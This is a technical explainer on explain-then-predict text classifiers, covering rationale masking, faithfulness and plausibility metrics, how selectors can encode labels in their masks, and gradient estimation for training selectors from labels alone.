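# Explain-then-predict text classifiers: how they work, why they are called interpretable, and what they cost to train

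## What an explain-then-predict classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or supported and refuted for factual claims. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a reader can tell almost nothing from their arithmetic about which words mattered to the label. An explain-then-predict classifier uses two networks. The first picks out some of the words, and the second assigns the label from those words alone, so they serve as the explanation of the label. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have worked on the design since 2016, mostly for sentiment analysis, fact-checking and reading comprehension.

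### One review, step by step

Take an invented review of eleven words: "The cast is charming but the film is a tedious mess." The correct label is negative.

The first network, the selector, takes in the whole review and computes the probability that each word belongs in the explanation. Rounding these probabilities to zero or one gives the mask, a string with one digit per word. For example, the mask 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 keeps "film", "tedious" and "mess". These three words are the rationale, the part of the input put forward as the reason for the label. The second network, the predictor, receives only the rationale, without other words such as "charming", and outputs "negative".

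In the notation of *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), the text is X = [x₁, …, xₙ], the mask is M = [m₁, …, mₙ] with every mᵢ either 0 or 1, and the rationale is

R = M ⊙ X = [m₁x₁, …, mₙxₙ].

The sign ⊙ means position-by-position multiplication, so a zero in the mask blanks out the word at that position. The predictor then computes the label from R. How to represent a blank is an implementation choice. In *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021) replace each dropped word with a full stop, which preserves the layout of the original text.

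A standard classifier works in the opposite order. It takes in all eleven words and outputs "negative" without an explanation. To get one, someone has to run a second procedure on the trained model, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Some procedures delete words and record how far the probability of the label falls. Others compute gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the numbers representing each word change slightly. LIME, a widely used tool, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple, readable model to the outputs. All of these procedures score each word, and the highest-scoring words make up the rationale.

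That rationale may well consist of "film", "tedious" and "mess" again. But the standard classifier read all eleven words, including "charming", so the rationale is only an estimate of how it used them. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) cites earlier findings that different scoring methods give inconsistent or even conflicting explanations of the same model on the same input. Nobody has the true explanation to check them against. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) gives this difficulty of explaining classifiers that weren't designed to be explainable as the reason for building a selector into the model from the start.

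### Extractive and free-text, faithful and plausible

A rationale made of words from the input is an extractive explanation. In a free-text explanation, the model writes its own sentence instead. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected free-text explanations for pairs of sentences. In one pair, one sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the other describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The annotator explained the contradiction by writing that holding a stick "implies using hands", a link that no selection of words from the two sentences could supply. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets with human explanations, recommends free text for reasoning tasks in which the explanation needs information from outside the input. Extraction is the natural choice for a film review, because the evidence is usually in the text.

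Explanations of either form can be good in two largely unrelated senses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a standard classifier had learned only that reviews containing "but" tend to be negative. The explanation "tedious mess" would be plausible but unfaithful, because the model actually relied on "but", which few people would find convincing as an explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since it gives the judge unwarranted confidence.

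They also warn against testing faithfulness by measuring how well people perform when given an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights show nothing about how the system reached its output.

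### How researchers score a rationale

Plausibility usually comes down to overlap with a human rationale, that is, with the words that a person marked as the reason for the label. Say a person marks "is a tedious mess" in the review above. The selector kept "film", "tedious" and "mess", so two words coincide. Precision, the share of the selected words that the person also marked, is 2/3. Recall, the share of the person's words that the selector found, is 2/4. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

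token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.5 / 1.167 ≈ 0.57.

The selector kept both words that express the verdict, but it still scores 0.57 because it also kept "film" and left out "is a". Partly for such reasons, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) also reports a more lenient count, in which a selected passage matches a human passage if the words they share make up more than half of all the words that appear in either.

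For faithfulness the usual measures are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both require a model that accepts the text in any state, whole or cut. Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts from the full text, and p(ŷ | …) the probability that it gives this class for a particular input. DeYoung and colleagues define

sufficiency = p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | rationale alone),

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | full text) − p(ŷ | text without the rationale).

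Suppose the standard classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.84 on the rationale "film tedious mess", and 0.30 on the remaining text, "The cast is charming but the is a". Sufficiency is 0.90 minus 0.84, or 0.06, and a low score is good because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 minus 0.30, or 0.60, and a high score is good because it means the probability falls sharply without the rationale. A negative comprehensiveness score would mean that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed.

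Other papers reverse the first measure so that higher is better for both. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) do this by subtracting the difference from 1, after setting negative differences to zero. They then rescale both scores against the model's behaviour on an empty text, because an empty rationale can otherwise score highly. On a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, the model was so biased towards "no attack" that an empty rationale for a harmless comment earned a sufficiency of 0.971 out of 1. The rescaled sufficiency measures how much of the gap between the empty text and the full text the rationale closes. In the running example, if the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 on an empty review, that gap is 0.40, and the same rationale receives three different pairs of scores.

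| Convention | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.06 (lower is better) | 0.60 (higher is better) |
| Carton and colleagues | 0.94 (higher is better) | 0.60 (higher is better) |
| Carton and colleagues, rescaled | 0.85 (higher is better) | 1.00 (higher is better; 1.5 before capping) |

The score is 1.5 because the leftover words praise the cast, which pushes the model further from "negative" than no words at all would. For methods that score words instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and average the results. Because formulas vary, scores from two papers can be compared only after checking how each was calculated.

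Even with the formulas settled, these measures are imprecise, and small differences in them are weak evidence. A review with its key words cut out is unlike the texts the model was trained on, so the probability may fall as much because the text is damaged as because evidence is missing. Zhao and Aletras tested how often such measures rate a real scoring method above random scores. Averaged over five methods and four datasets, rescaled comprehensiveness did so in about 39 percent of comparisons. A gentler version, which blanks out parts of each word's numerical representation in proportion to its score, did so in about 53 percent.

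For an explain-then-predict classifier, the comparison has no baseline because the predictor never receives the full text in normal use. DeYoung and colleagues do not compute the two measures for these models. They treat the models as faithful by construction and report only prediction quality and agreement with human rationales.

### Where the design and its name come from

Human rationales are older than the two-network design. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used them to try to get accurate classifiers from fewer labelled texts. Annotators highlighted the phrases in film reviews that would tell someone whether to see the film. The researchers then made contrast examples, which were copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted. They trained a support vector machine, which draws a boundary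 between two classes, to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. The finished classifier still used the whole review as input and produced no rationale. Comprehensiveness descends from these contrast examples. DeYoung and colleagues delete the rationale in the same way, but to test a model rather than train one.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) made the rationale the predictor's only input. They required the rationale to be short and to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. In one example, a beer review with five stars for look, the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They trained the model without human rationales, using the ratings and a penalty for long or scattered selections.

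Researchers have never settled on standard terms. Lei and colleagues call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, while DeYoung and colleagues, describing the same model, call the selector the encoder and the predictor the decoder. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* uses the term "select-then-predict". Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer "highlight" to "rationale" because they think "rationale" suggests human-like intent.

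Zhang and colleagues introduced the name "explain-then-predict" for the extractive family in 2021, along with ExPred, a model whose selector learns from human rationales as well as labels. Camburu and colleagues had used almost the same name three years earlier for a model that writes a sentence of explanation and then predicts the label from that sentence alone. More recent usage is looser. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) applies the term to systems that write an explanation and then infer the label from both the explanation and the original input. A predictor that still has the input can predict the label without using the explanation, so the design no longer guarantees that the label came from the explanation.

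### The shared test material

Most comparisons between these models use a small set of public datasets. DeYoung and colleagues put seven of these datasets into a common format in the ERASER benchmark (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning), which includes human rationales for each dataset and the measures described above.

Movie Reviews comes from Zaidan and colleagues. It holds 2,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. In the ERASER version, the reviews average 774 words and punctuation marks combined. FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, pairs claims with passages from Wikipedia, and ERASER keeps about 110,000 claims that the passage either supports or refutes. MultiRC is a reading comprehension set in which the answer depends on several sentences of a passage. The ERASER version has about 32,000 items, each a question with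 one candidate answer to mark true or false.

Lei and colleagues used the BeerAdvocate dataset, which is not in ERASER. It contains about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste. For 994 of the reviews, annotators recorded which aspect each sentence describes. Wiegreffe and Marasović leave the dataset out of their survey because it was retracted, but early results on label-only training depend heavily on it.

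Human rationales in these datasets are a less reliable standard than gold labels. When DeYoung and colleagues had people re-annotate Movie Reviews, individual annotators reached an average token F1 of 0.80 against the majority vote. The original annotators were also allowed to stop once they had marked enough evidence to be convincing. Their rationales cover about 9 percent of the training text, compared with 19 percent in the fifty validation reviews for which annotators marked all the evidence. A selector therefore loses precision when it picks good evidence that the original annotator skipped.

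### The guarantee and its price

The design's main attraction is that it restricts which words the predictor receives. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes models of this type as the most popular inherently interpretable models in language processing, but argues that they are less interpretable than people expect, in part because a selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of words. Jacovi and Goldberg object more generally to calling any model inherently interpretable without evidence, writing that inherent interpretability "is a claim until proven otherwise". Knowing which words the predictor received is useful, but it doesn't explain why the selector kept those words or how the predictor used them.

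Reducing the annotation needed for an explain-then-predict classifier tends to make it harder to train. Human rationales require people to read the texts and mark the words that support each label. Without these rationales, the selector has to learn which words to keep from the class labels alone. An assessment of these classifiers should therefore cover what exactly the restricted input guarantees and how much annotation and training effort that guarantee requires.

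## What follows from predicting on the rationale alone

### The exclusion guarantee

Write x for the text, s for the selector and f for the predictor. The selector computes a mask m = s(x), and the model's output is

ŷ(x) = f(m ⊙ x), where m = s(x).

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the design by this formula, which guarantees that two texts x and x′ get the same label if they leave the same masked input, so that s(x) ⊙ x = s(x′) ⊙ x′. Changing an unselected word therefore cannot change the output while the mask stays fixed. A standard classifier does not guarantee this. In the review "The cast is charming but the film is a tedious mess", the rationale was "film", "tedious" and "mess". If "wooden" replaces "charming" and the selector still keeps the same three words, the probability of "negative" stays exactly the same.

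An unselected word can affect the label only by changing the mask. The selector reads the whole review, so replacing "charming" may bring the new word into the rationale or push "film" out of it.

Small changes in wording often change the mask. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth, Shah and Zhou trained two models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, using five grades of sentiment. They replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a near-synonym, such as "slice" for "piece", and looked only at replacements that left the predicted label unchanged. The rationale still changed in about 34 percent of cases for one model and 23 percent for the other. In the less stable model, over 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more positions away. The experiment shows how sensitive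 the mask is, but because it excluded cases where the label changed, it doesn't show how often an unselected word changes the label by changing the mask.

Predicting on the rationale alone guarantees only that the predictor does not use the excluded words. Dai and Goebel (2026) write in *Learn from A Rationalist* that the design guarantees that the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. This is slightly too strong, because the predictor may ignore a selected word such as "film". A penalty on length encourages the selector to drop unused words, but it cannot ensure that none remain, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

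### Where the masking has to happen

The formula describes a real program only if the program blanks out the unselected words before the predictor combines information from different words. Most current text classifiers are transformers, such as BERT. A transformer starts with one vector of numbers per word, the word's embedding, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every word's vector using the vectors of the other words, so after the first layer the vector for "tedious" already depends on "charming".

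Suppose a programmer tries to save computing time by running one network over the full review and applying the mask to its final vectors h₁(x), …, hₙ(x). The predictor then computes f(m ⊙ h(x)), where each retained vector depends on all eleven words. Replacing "charming" can now change the label even if the mask stays fixed, so the guarantee no longer holds. The user can't tell this from the rationale, which shows the same three highlighted words as before.

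To keep the predictor from using any vector computed from the full text, Dai and Goebel multiply the embeddings by the mask first and run the rest of the network on the result. Zhang and colleagues apply the mask to the text itself, before a separate BERT model reads it. The network that selects the rationale and the one that predicts from it may share trained weights, as long as the second pass starts again from the masked text.

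The zeros in the mask also have to be exact. One of the two models in the synonym experiment multiplies each word's embedding by a number between 0 and 1 and counts the word as selected if the number is above zero. Words with a multiplier of zero are absent from the predictor's input, but the selected words' multipliers still affect that input, and a plain highlight doesn't show them. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) blends every input feature with a replacement value in some proportion. This makes training easier, but even a feature with a weight of 0.05 still affects the predictor's input.

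### What the blanks give away

Correct masking still passes on more than the selected words. When Zhang and colleagues replace each dropped word with a full stop, the running example becomes

. . . . . . film . . tedious mess

and the predictor can tell how long the review was and where the three words stood. Zero vectors have the same effect if the network adds position information afterwards, as Dai and Goebel's does. There is a good reason to keep positions, since "not" matters more when it stands next to "good". But the input now displays the mask itself. An eleven-word text has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible masks, and a choice between two labels needs only two of them. A selector could keep any word from the first half of a positive review and any word from the second half of a negative one, and the predictor could read off the label without using the words at all.

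In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that joint training can reward encoding the label in the choice of features. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many input positions as classes, and that the training objective penalises longer selections. Under these assumptions, the best solution selects at most one feature, whose position encodes the class. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, they trained an existing method, L2X, to select a single pixel per image. The predictor identified the digit with 96 percent accuracy, far more than the brightness of one pixel could support.

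Deleting the blanks hides the positions of the retained words, but not how many there are or which words were chosen. Ellinson and colleagues instead fill the gaps with random values. If these follow the true distribution of the missing values given the retained ones, the predictor cannot distinguish real values from replacements, and the mask carries no signal. That distribution is hard to model, so in practice they draw each value independently, according to how common it is in the data. A predictor would then have to learn which combinations of values are unnatural before it could detect the replacements. They found no leakage in experiments on tables of numbers, digit images and gene measurements. The protection would probably be weaker for text, because independently drawn words form obvious nonsense that a pretrained language model can easily detect.

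### The case for building the explanation in

Dai and Goebel begin their case for the design by arguing that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. Jethani and colleagues cite supporting findings that many gradient-based estimates of importance did no better than a random ranking, and that some methods produced acceptable-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. An explain-then-predict model can show what its predictor received without such estimates.

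The split into two networks also helps people diagnose errors. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a developer who wants to know whether a model selected the wrong words or predicted the wrong label from the right ones, since the two faults need different fixes. Someone disputing a decision can likewise object that the model left out a relevant passage or that the highlighted passage doesn't support the outcome.

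Predicting on the rationale alone usually lowers accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg compiled error rates for these models and for classifiers of the same architecture that read the full text. On the IMDB film reviews, the model of Lei and colleagues made 22 percent more errors than its full-text counterpart, and on the smaller Movie Reviews set it made 160 percent more. For FRESH, a method that trains the selector and the predictor separately, the increases were 15 and 20 percent. Architectures differ across the comparison, so the figures are a better guide to the size of the accuracy loss than to the ranking of the methods.

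Post-hoc methods have also improved. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, take an ordinary trained classifier and use gradient descent to search for a mask that selects words from each text. The selected words must give the class a high score and the remaining words a low one, and the selection should be small and in connected stretches. Their method achieved state-of-the-art results in extracting whole paragraphs as rationales, without a specially trained model. The case for explain-then-predict models therefore has to rest on keeping words outside the rationale from affecting the label, rather than on the quality of the rationales. Brinner and Zarrieß's method doesn't do this, because the classifier's label still comes from the full text. The search also runs the classifier on partly blanked texts, and they acknowledge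 that networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data.

### A selector that computes the label itself

Zheng and colleagues use a toy model to show that words excluded from the rationale can still affect the prediction. Inside their selector, a standard, uninterpretable classifier reads the whole text. The selector then keeps the first word of the text if the classifier's result is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor learns to classify the text by the number of words it receives.

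| Review | Hidden classifier | Rationale | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cast is charming but the film is a tedious mess | negative | The cast | negative |
| The cast is wooden and the film is a tedious mess | negative | The cast | negative |
| The cast is charming and the film is a quiet triumph | positive | The | positive |

The model fully satisfies the guarantee. No word outside the rationale reaches the predictor, and the first two reviews, which are identical after masking, get the same label. The model is also as accurate as the hidden classifier. But "tedious mess" determined the outcome in the first two rows, even though it appears in neither rationale.

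Nobody would accept "The cast" as an explanation, so Zheng and colleagues change the selection rule to hide the classifier's role. The selector keeps the three most positive words if the hidden classifier's result is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative. These rationales look sensible, although the selection still depends on a black box. Zheng and colleagues then propose training a single network to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selection rule, so that it looks like an ordinary selector from the outside. A flexible enough network could learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

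Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a precise test for the problem. A rationale encodes if, for some set of selections that occurs with positive probability,

P(label | the selector chose these words) ≠ P(label | the text has these words in these places).

In the toy model, perhaps half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive, so the right-hand side is 0.5 for the rationale "The". The left-hand side is close to 1, because the selector keeps a single word only after a positive result. The difference comes from information that the predictor gets from the selection itself.

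Encoding can also occur when the selected words are informative. Puli and colleagues give an example with three independent random bits, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and when c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. A selector that shows a when c is 1, and b otherwise, lets the predictor reach 90 percent accuracy. But a alone predicts the label only 70 percent of the time, because it matches the label in 90 percent of cases when c is 1 and 50 percent when c is 0. The other 20 points come from c, which the rationale never includes. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours leaving out such switching features, and give a medical example. In patients with chest pain, the blood marker troponin indicates whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A model could select the right image each time without ever showing the troponin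 value that determined the choice.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a less noticeable version, which they call the dominant selector. In their invented example, a review says that a film about the history of Iran was interesting but disappointingly short. The selector has learned from skewed data to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but also to imitate human rationales, which avoid such reasons. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the label. The rationale is plausible and the predictor did use it, but a user would mistake the selector's bias for a misreading of one word.

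To test whether such codes are possible in trained models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without seeing the words. The table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly on short film-review sentences (SST-2), news items in four topics (AG News) and long film reviews (IMDB).

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
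|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| AG News | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |

The masks carry some information about the label, and they carry more when the two networks train together. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove the predictor uses it. A selector that chooses words only for their meaning would also produce masks that correlate with the label if, for instance, critics tend to put their complaints at the end of a review. The result does show that the bottleneck doesn't prevent the selector from encoding the label in the mask.

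### Replies, and what survives

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a predict-select-verify scheme in which the predictor labels the full text first, so the selector cannot influence the label. The selector then looks for words that lead the predictor to the same label on their own, and the model checks that they do. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* similarly uses one network that classifies the unaltered text and learns to mark the words that support its result. Both approaches remove the dominant selector by basing the decision on the full text. Their highlights are therefore evidence for the decision, but any other word may have contributed to it as well.

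Zheng and colleagues reject this remedy. The check runs the classifier on sentences with parts missing, where its output may be arbitrary, although Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by including randomly cut texts in the training data. Zheng and colleagues want a selector that people can understand to produce the rationale before the prediction is made. They don't say how to build such a selector, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for interpreting a network of this kind.

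Other researchers keep the order and try to stop the two networks from developing a code. Jethani and colleagues first train the predictor on inputs with randomly removed features, and only then train the selector to work with it. The predictor therefore cannot learn a particular selector's code. The drawback, as Ellinson and colleagues point out, is that the predictor must handle every possible subset of the input, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature.

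Jethani and colleagues also use a predictor of this kind to score other models' rationales, and call this EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues proved that a rationale with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when a limit on length makes that score unattainable, an encoding rationale can score higher than one that doesn't encode. In the three-bit example, the selector that switches between a and b scores higher than one that always shows c. Puli and colleagues therefore developed another score, STRIPE-X, which directly measures the dependence between selection and label, and used it to detect encoding in large language models' explanations of the sentiment of film reviews.

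Another reply, *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), adds an opponent to training. It trains the predictor, Arthur, with two selectors. Merlin picks features that help Arthur find the right class, and Morgana picks features that mislead him. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the features, and he may answer "Don't know!". Suppose that photographs of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree that sea means boat and sky means island, but Morgana would then send the sky from a boat picture or the sea from an island picture, and Arthur would have to stop trusting either feature.

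This implies that if the best possible Arthur still fails on a share ε of inputs, either because Merlin cannot convince him or because the strongest Morgana deceives him, then at least a share 1 − ε of the data forms a subset in which Merlin's features determine the class completely. The features need not determine the class in the full dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which ε is only 1/7 although each selected feature is equally common in both classes. This happens when the features are concentrated in a few examples of one class and spread across many examples of the other. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on their framework, repeats the caveat.

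These replies limit how much a selection can convey beyond its words, but none of them explains why the selector chose those words. The predictor did assign the label from these words alone, which is true by construction and easy to verify in the code. It does not follow that the model reached the label because of these words, since that also depends on what happened inside the selector. A rationale that leaves out nationality, for example, does not show that the decision was independent of it, unless the selector also worked without that information. "Interpretable by design" therefore fairly describes the interface between the two networks but overstates the interpretability of the whole model.

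### Why the usual faithfulness scores fit badly

Sufficiency needs a prediction from the full text, which the predictor never receives in normal use. Using the model's normal output instead makes both terms f(m ⊙ x), so the score is always zero. Passing the full text directly to the predictor gives it an input unlike the short fragments it was trained on. Comprehensiveness has the same problem because it needs a prediction from the leftover words. In the toy model, the predictor would receive nine words after learning only to tell one word from two.

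A test called ROAR trains a new classifier on the cut texts so that they are familiar to it. But Jethani and colleagues point out that the new classifier can also learn the selector's code, and Puli and colleagues proved that ROAR can give its best score to an encoding rationale.

Even for standard classifiers, it is uncertain what sufficiency measures. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested the common assumption that a good sufficiency score identifies an informative rationale. They used human rationales from six datasets, which they divided into 14 tasks. The datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, argument detection, inference between sentences and two grammatical or name-finding tasks. For each task, they trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters, three times each. They calculated sufficiency with the formula of DeYoung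 and colleagues (full-text probability minus rationale probability), so low scores should indicate informative rationales.

They then compared the sufficiency scores with how well a model could learn to identify the rationale words, and with how much a classifier improved when training shifted its attention (the weights it uses to combine words) towards the rationale. If sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is, low scores should correlate with better results on both.

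Across datasets, the expected relation between sufficiency and improvement appeared only for BERT, and it was not statistically significant (correlation −0.49, p = 0.33). Sufficiency was also unrelated to how easily models identified rationale words. For individual texts, the relation tended to be the opposite of the expected one. Kamp and colleagues compared the tenth of texts with the highest scores, where the rationale was least sufficient, with the tenth that had the lowest. On the task where attention training had helped each model most, the trained model was right more often on the high-scoring texts than on the low-scoring ones, by 62 percentage points for BERT, 75 for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and 1 for ModernBERT.

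Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the influence of the surrounding words more than the strength of the rationale, and they rename it "contextual impact". Part of the reversed pattern may come from the formula. If the class in question is the correct one, a score of 0.6 is possible only when the full text gives that class a probability of at least 0.6, which in a two-class task means the prediction from the full text is correct. Either way, readers can learn little about a rationale from its sufficiency score without the two probabilities used to calculate it.

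### Whether people understand the model better

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can predict a model's label from its rationale in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They built LimitedInk, an explain-then-predict model that selects a rationale of a specified length, and used it on 100 film reviews that it had labelled correctly. Participants recruited online saw only the rationale, at 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent of the review's length, and guessed the whole review's sentiment. Other participants saw random selections of the same length. The study had 110 participants, who completed 1,169 assignments.

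With 10 percent of the text shown, people who saw the model's rationales guessed correctly 61 percent of the time, against 63 percent for random words. Longer rationales did better, and the benefit began to level off at around 40 percent of the text. At that length, the F1 score for identifying negative reviews was 0.80 with the model's rationales and 0.70 with random words. A short rationale excludes more of the text, but people may not be able to tell from it what the predictor will output. Shen and colleagues tested only one model on one dataset, so the 40 percent figure may not hold for others.

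To test whether people understand the selector, Zheng and colleagues showed ten real examples of a model's selections to graduate students who knew machine learning. The students then saw pairs of sentences that differed by one near-synonym and had to match each sentence to its rationale. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, where guessing would give about 40. The sample is small, and the task is hard because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. Neither study asked people to study a model's rationales on some texts and then predict its label for a new one, which would test more directly whether people learn how the model behaves from its rationales.

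## Training the selector from class labels only

Most labelled text datasets contain no human rationales, so the selector has to learn from the correct labels and from how well the predictor does with the words the selector passes to it. Lei and colleagues showed in 2016 that this can work. Many later methods keep the core of their objective but change how training updates the selector.

### The objective

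Let x be the text, y the correct answer, f the predictor and m a mask with one digit per word. Lei and colleagues define the cost of a mask as

cost(m) = (f(m ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ mₜ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|.

The prediction loss is the squared difference between the predicted and correct ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Text classifiers usually use cross-entropy instead, which grows as the predicted probability of the correct class falls. The λ₁ term penalizes every selected word. The λ₂ term penalizes every switch between selected and unselected words, so it favours phrases over scattered words. The researcher fixes λ₁ and λ₂ before training.

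In the review "The cast is charming but the film is a tedious mess", the mask that keeps "film", "tedious" and "mess" has three selected words and three switches. Dropping "film" leaves two words and one switch. With λ₁ = 0.0003 per word and λ₂ = 0.0006 per switch, values that Lei and colleagues tried, the penalty falls from 0.0027 to 0.0012. Keeping "film" therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 0.0015. That is a large reduction for one word, since their network for predicting beer ratings from the full text had an average squared error of about 0.009.

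During training, the program draws masks at random according to the selector's probabilities and aims to minimize the average loss over the draws. Lei and colleagues built two selectors. One decides on each word independently of its other decisions. The other is recurrent and considers its earlier choices as it goes through the text, so it can learn to continue a phrase or avoid choosing the same word twice.

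### Why the selector gets no ordinary gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the program computes how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if small changes in the weights change the loss.

If the selector gives "tedious" a probability of 0.60, the mask value rounds to 1. Raising the probability to 0.61 leaves the mask, the rationale and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At 0.50 the mask jumps from 0 to 1, so the gradient is undefined there. The predictor learns normally because it comes after this choice, but the selector gets no gradient to learn from. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) describes this as the central difficulty in training any network with a hard choice in the middle.

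The average loss over all masks does change smoothly with the probabilities, so in principle the program could compute that instead. But a text of l words has 2ˡ masks, and each needs its own run of the predictor. The eleven-word review would need 2,048 runs, and a beer review of average length (145 words) would need more than 10⁴³.

Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks. Let p(m) be the probability that a selector with weights θ gives to mask m. The average cost is

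J = Σ p(m) cost(m),

where the sum runs over all masks. For a given mask, the cost does not depend on θ, so

∂J/∂θ = Σ cost(m) ∂p(m)/∂θ.

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∂p(m)/∂θ = p(m) ∂log p(m)/∂θ. Substituting this yields

∂J/∂θ = Σ p(m) cost(m) ∂log p(m)/∂θ = E[cost(m) ∂log p(m)/∂θ].

The last expression is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so the program can estimate it by drawing a few masks, computing cost(m) ∂log p(m)/∂θ for each and taking the mean. On average, this estimate equals the true gradient. The method is an instance of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. To estimate the predictor's gradient, the program only has to average the ordinary gradient over the same masks.

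### A text of two words

An example text with two tokens, "superb" and a full stop, shows why such estimates are noisy. The selector keeps each token with probability 0.5. The prediction loss is 0.04 if the predictor receives "superb" and 0.25 if it doesn't. With λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0, keeping only "superb" gives a total loss of 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14, the lowest of the four possible masks.

The selector outputs a number called a logit for each word and converts it into p, the probability of keeping that word. When words are selected independently, the derivative of log p(m) with respect to a word's logit is m − p, where m is 1 if the mask keeps the word and 0 if it doesn't. Here p is 0.5, so the derivative is +0.5 for a kept word and −0.5 for a dropped one. The table gives the resulting estimates for the logit of "superb".

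| Words kept | Cost | Gradient from this sample | Gradient after subtracting 0.245 from the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0025 |
| "superb" | 0.14 | +0.07 | −0.0525 |
| "." | 0.35 | −0.175 | −0.0525 |
| both | 0.24 | +0.12 | −0.0025 |
| Average | 0.245 | −0.0275 | −0.0275 |

Gradient descent moves a logit against its gradient, so the true gradient of −0.0275 makes the selector more likely to choose "superb", as it should. But the two masks that contain "superb" give positive gradient estimates, which make the selector less likely to choose it. Because every loss is positive, each update lowers the probability of the mask that was just sampled. The updates lower the probability of good masks less than that of bad ones, but this difference emerges only over many samples.

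Subtracting the mean cost of 0.245 gives all four estimates the correct sign. Their average stays the same because the factors +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out, but their standard deviation falls from 0.125 to 0.025. This correction, called a baseline, does not always fix the sign. For the full stop, the true gradient is +0.025, but two of the four estimates are still slightly negative with the baseline, at −0.0025.

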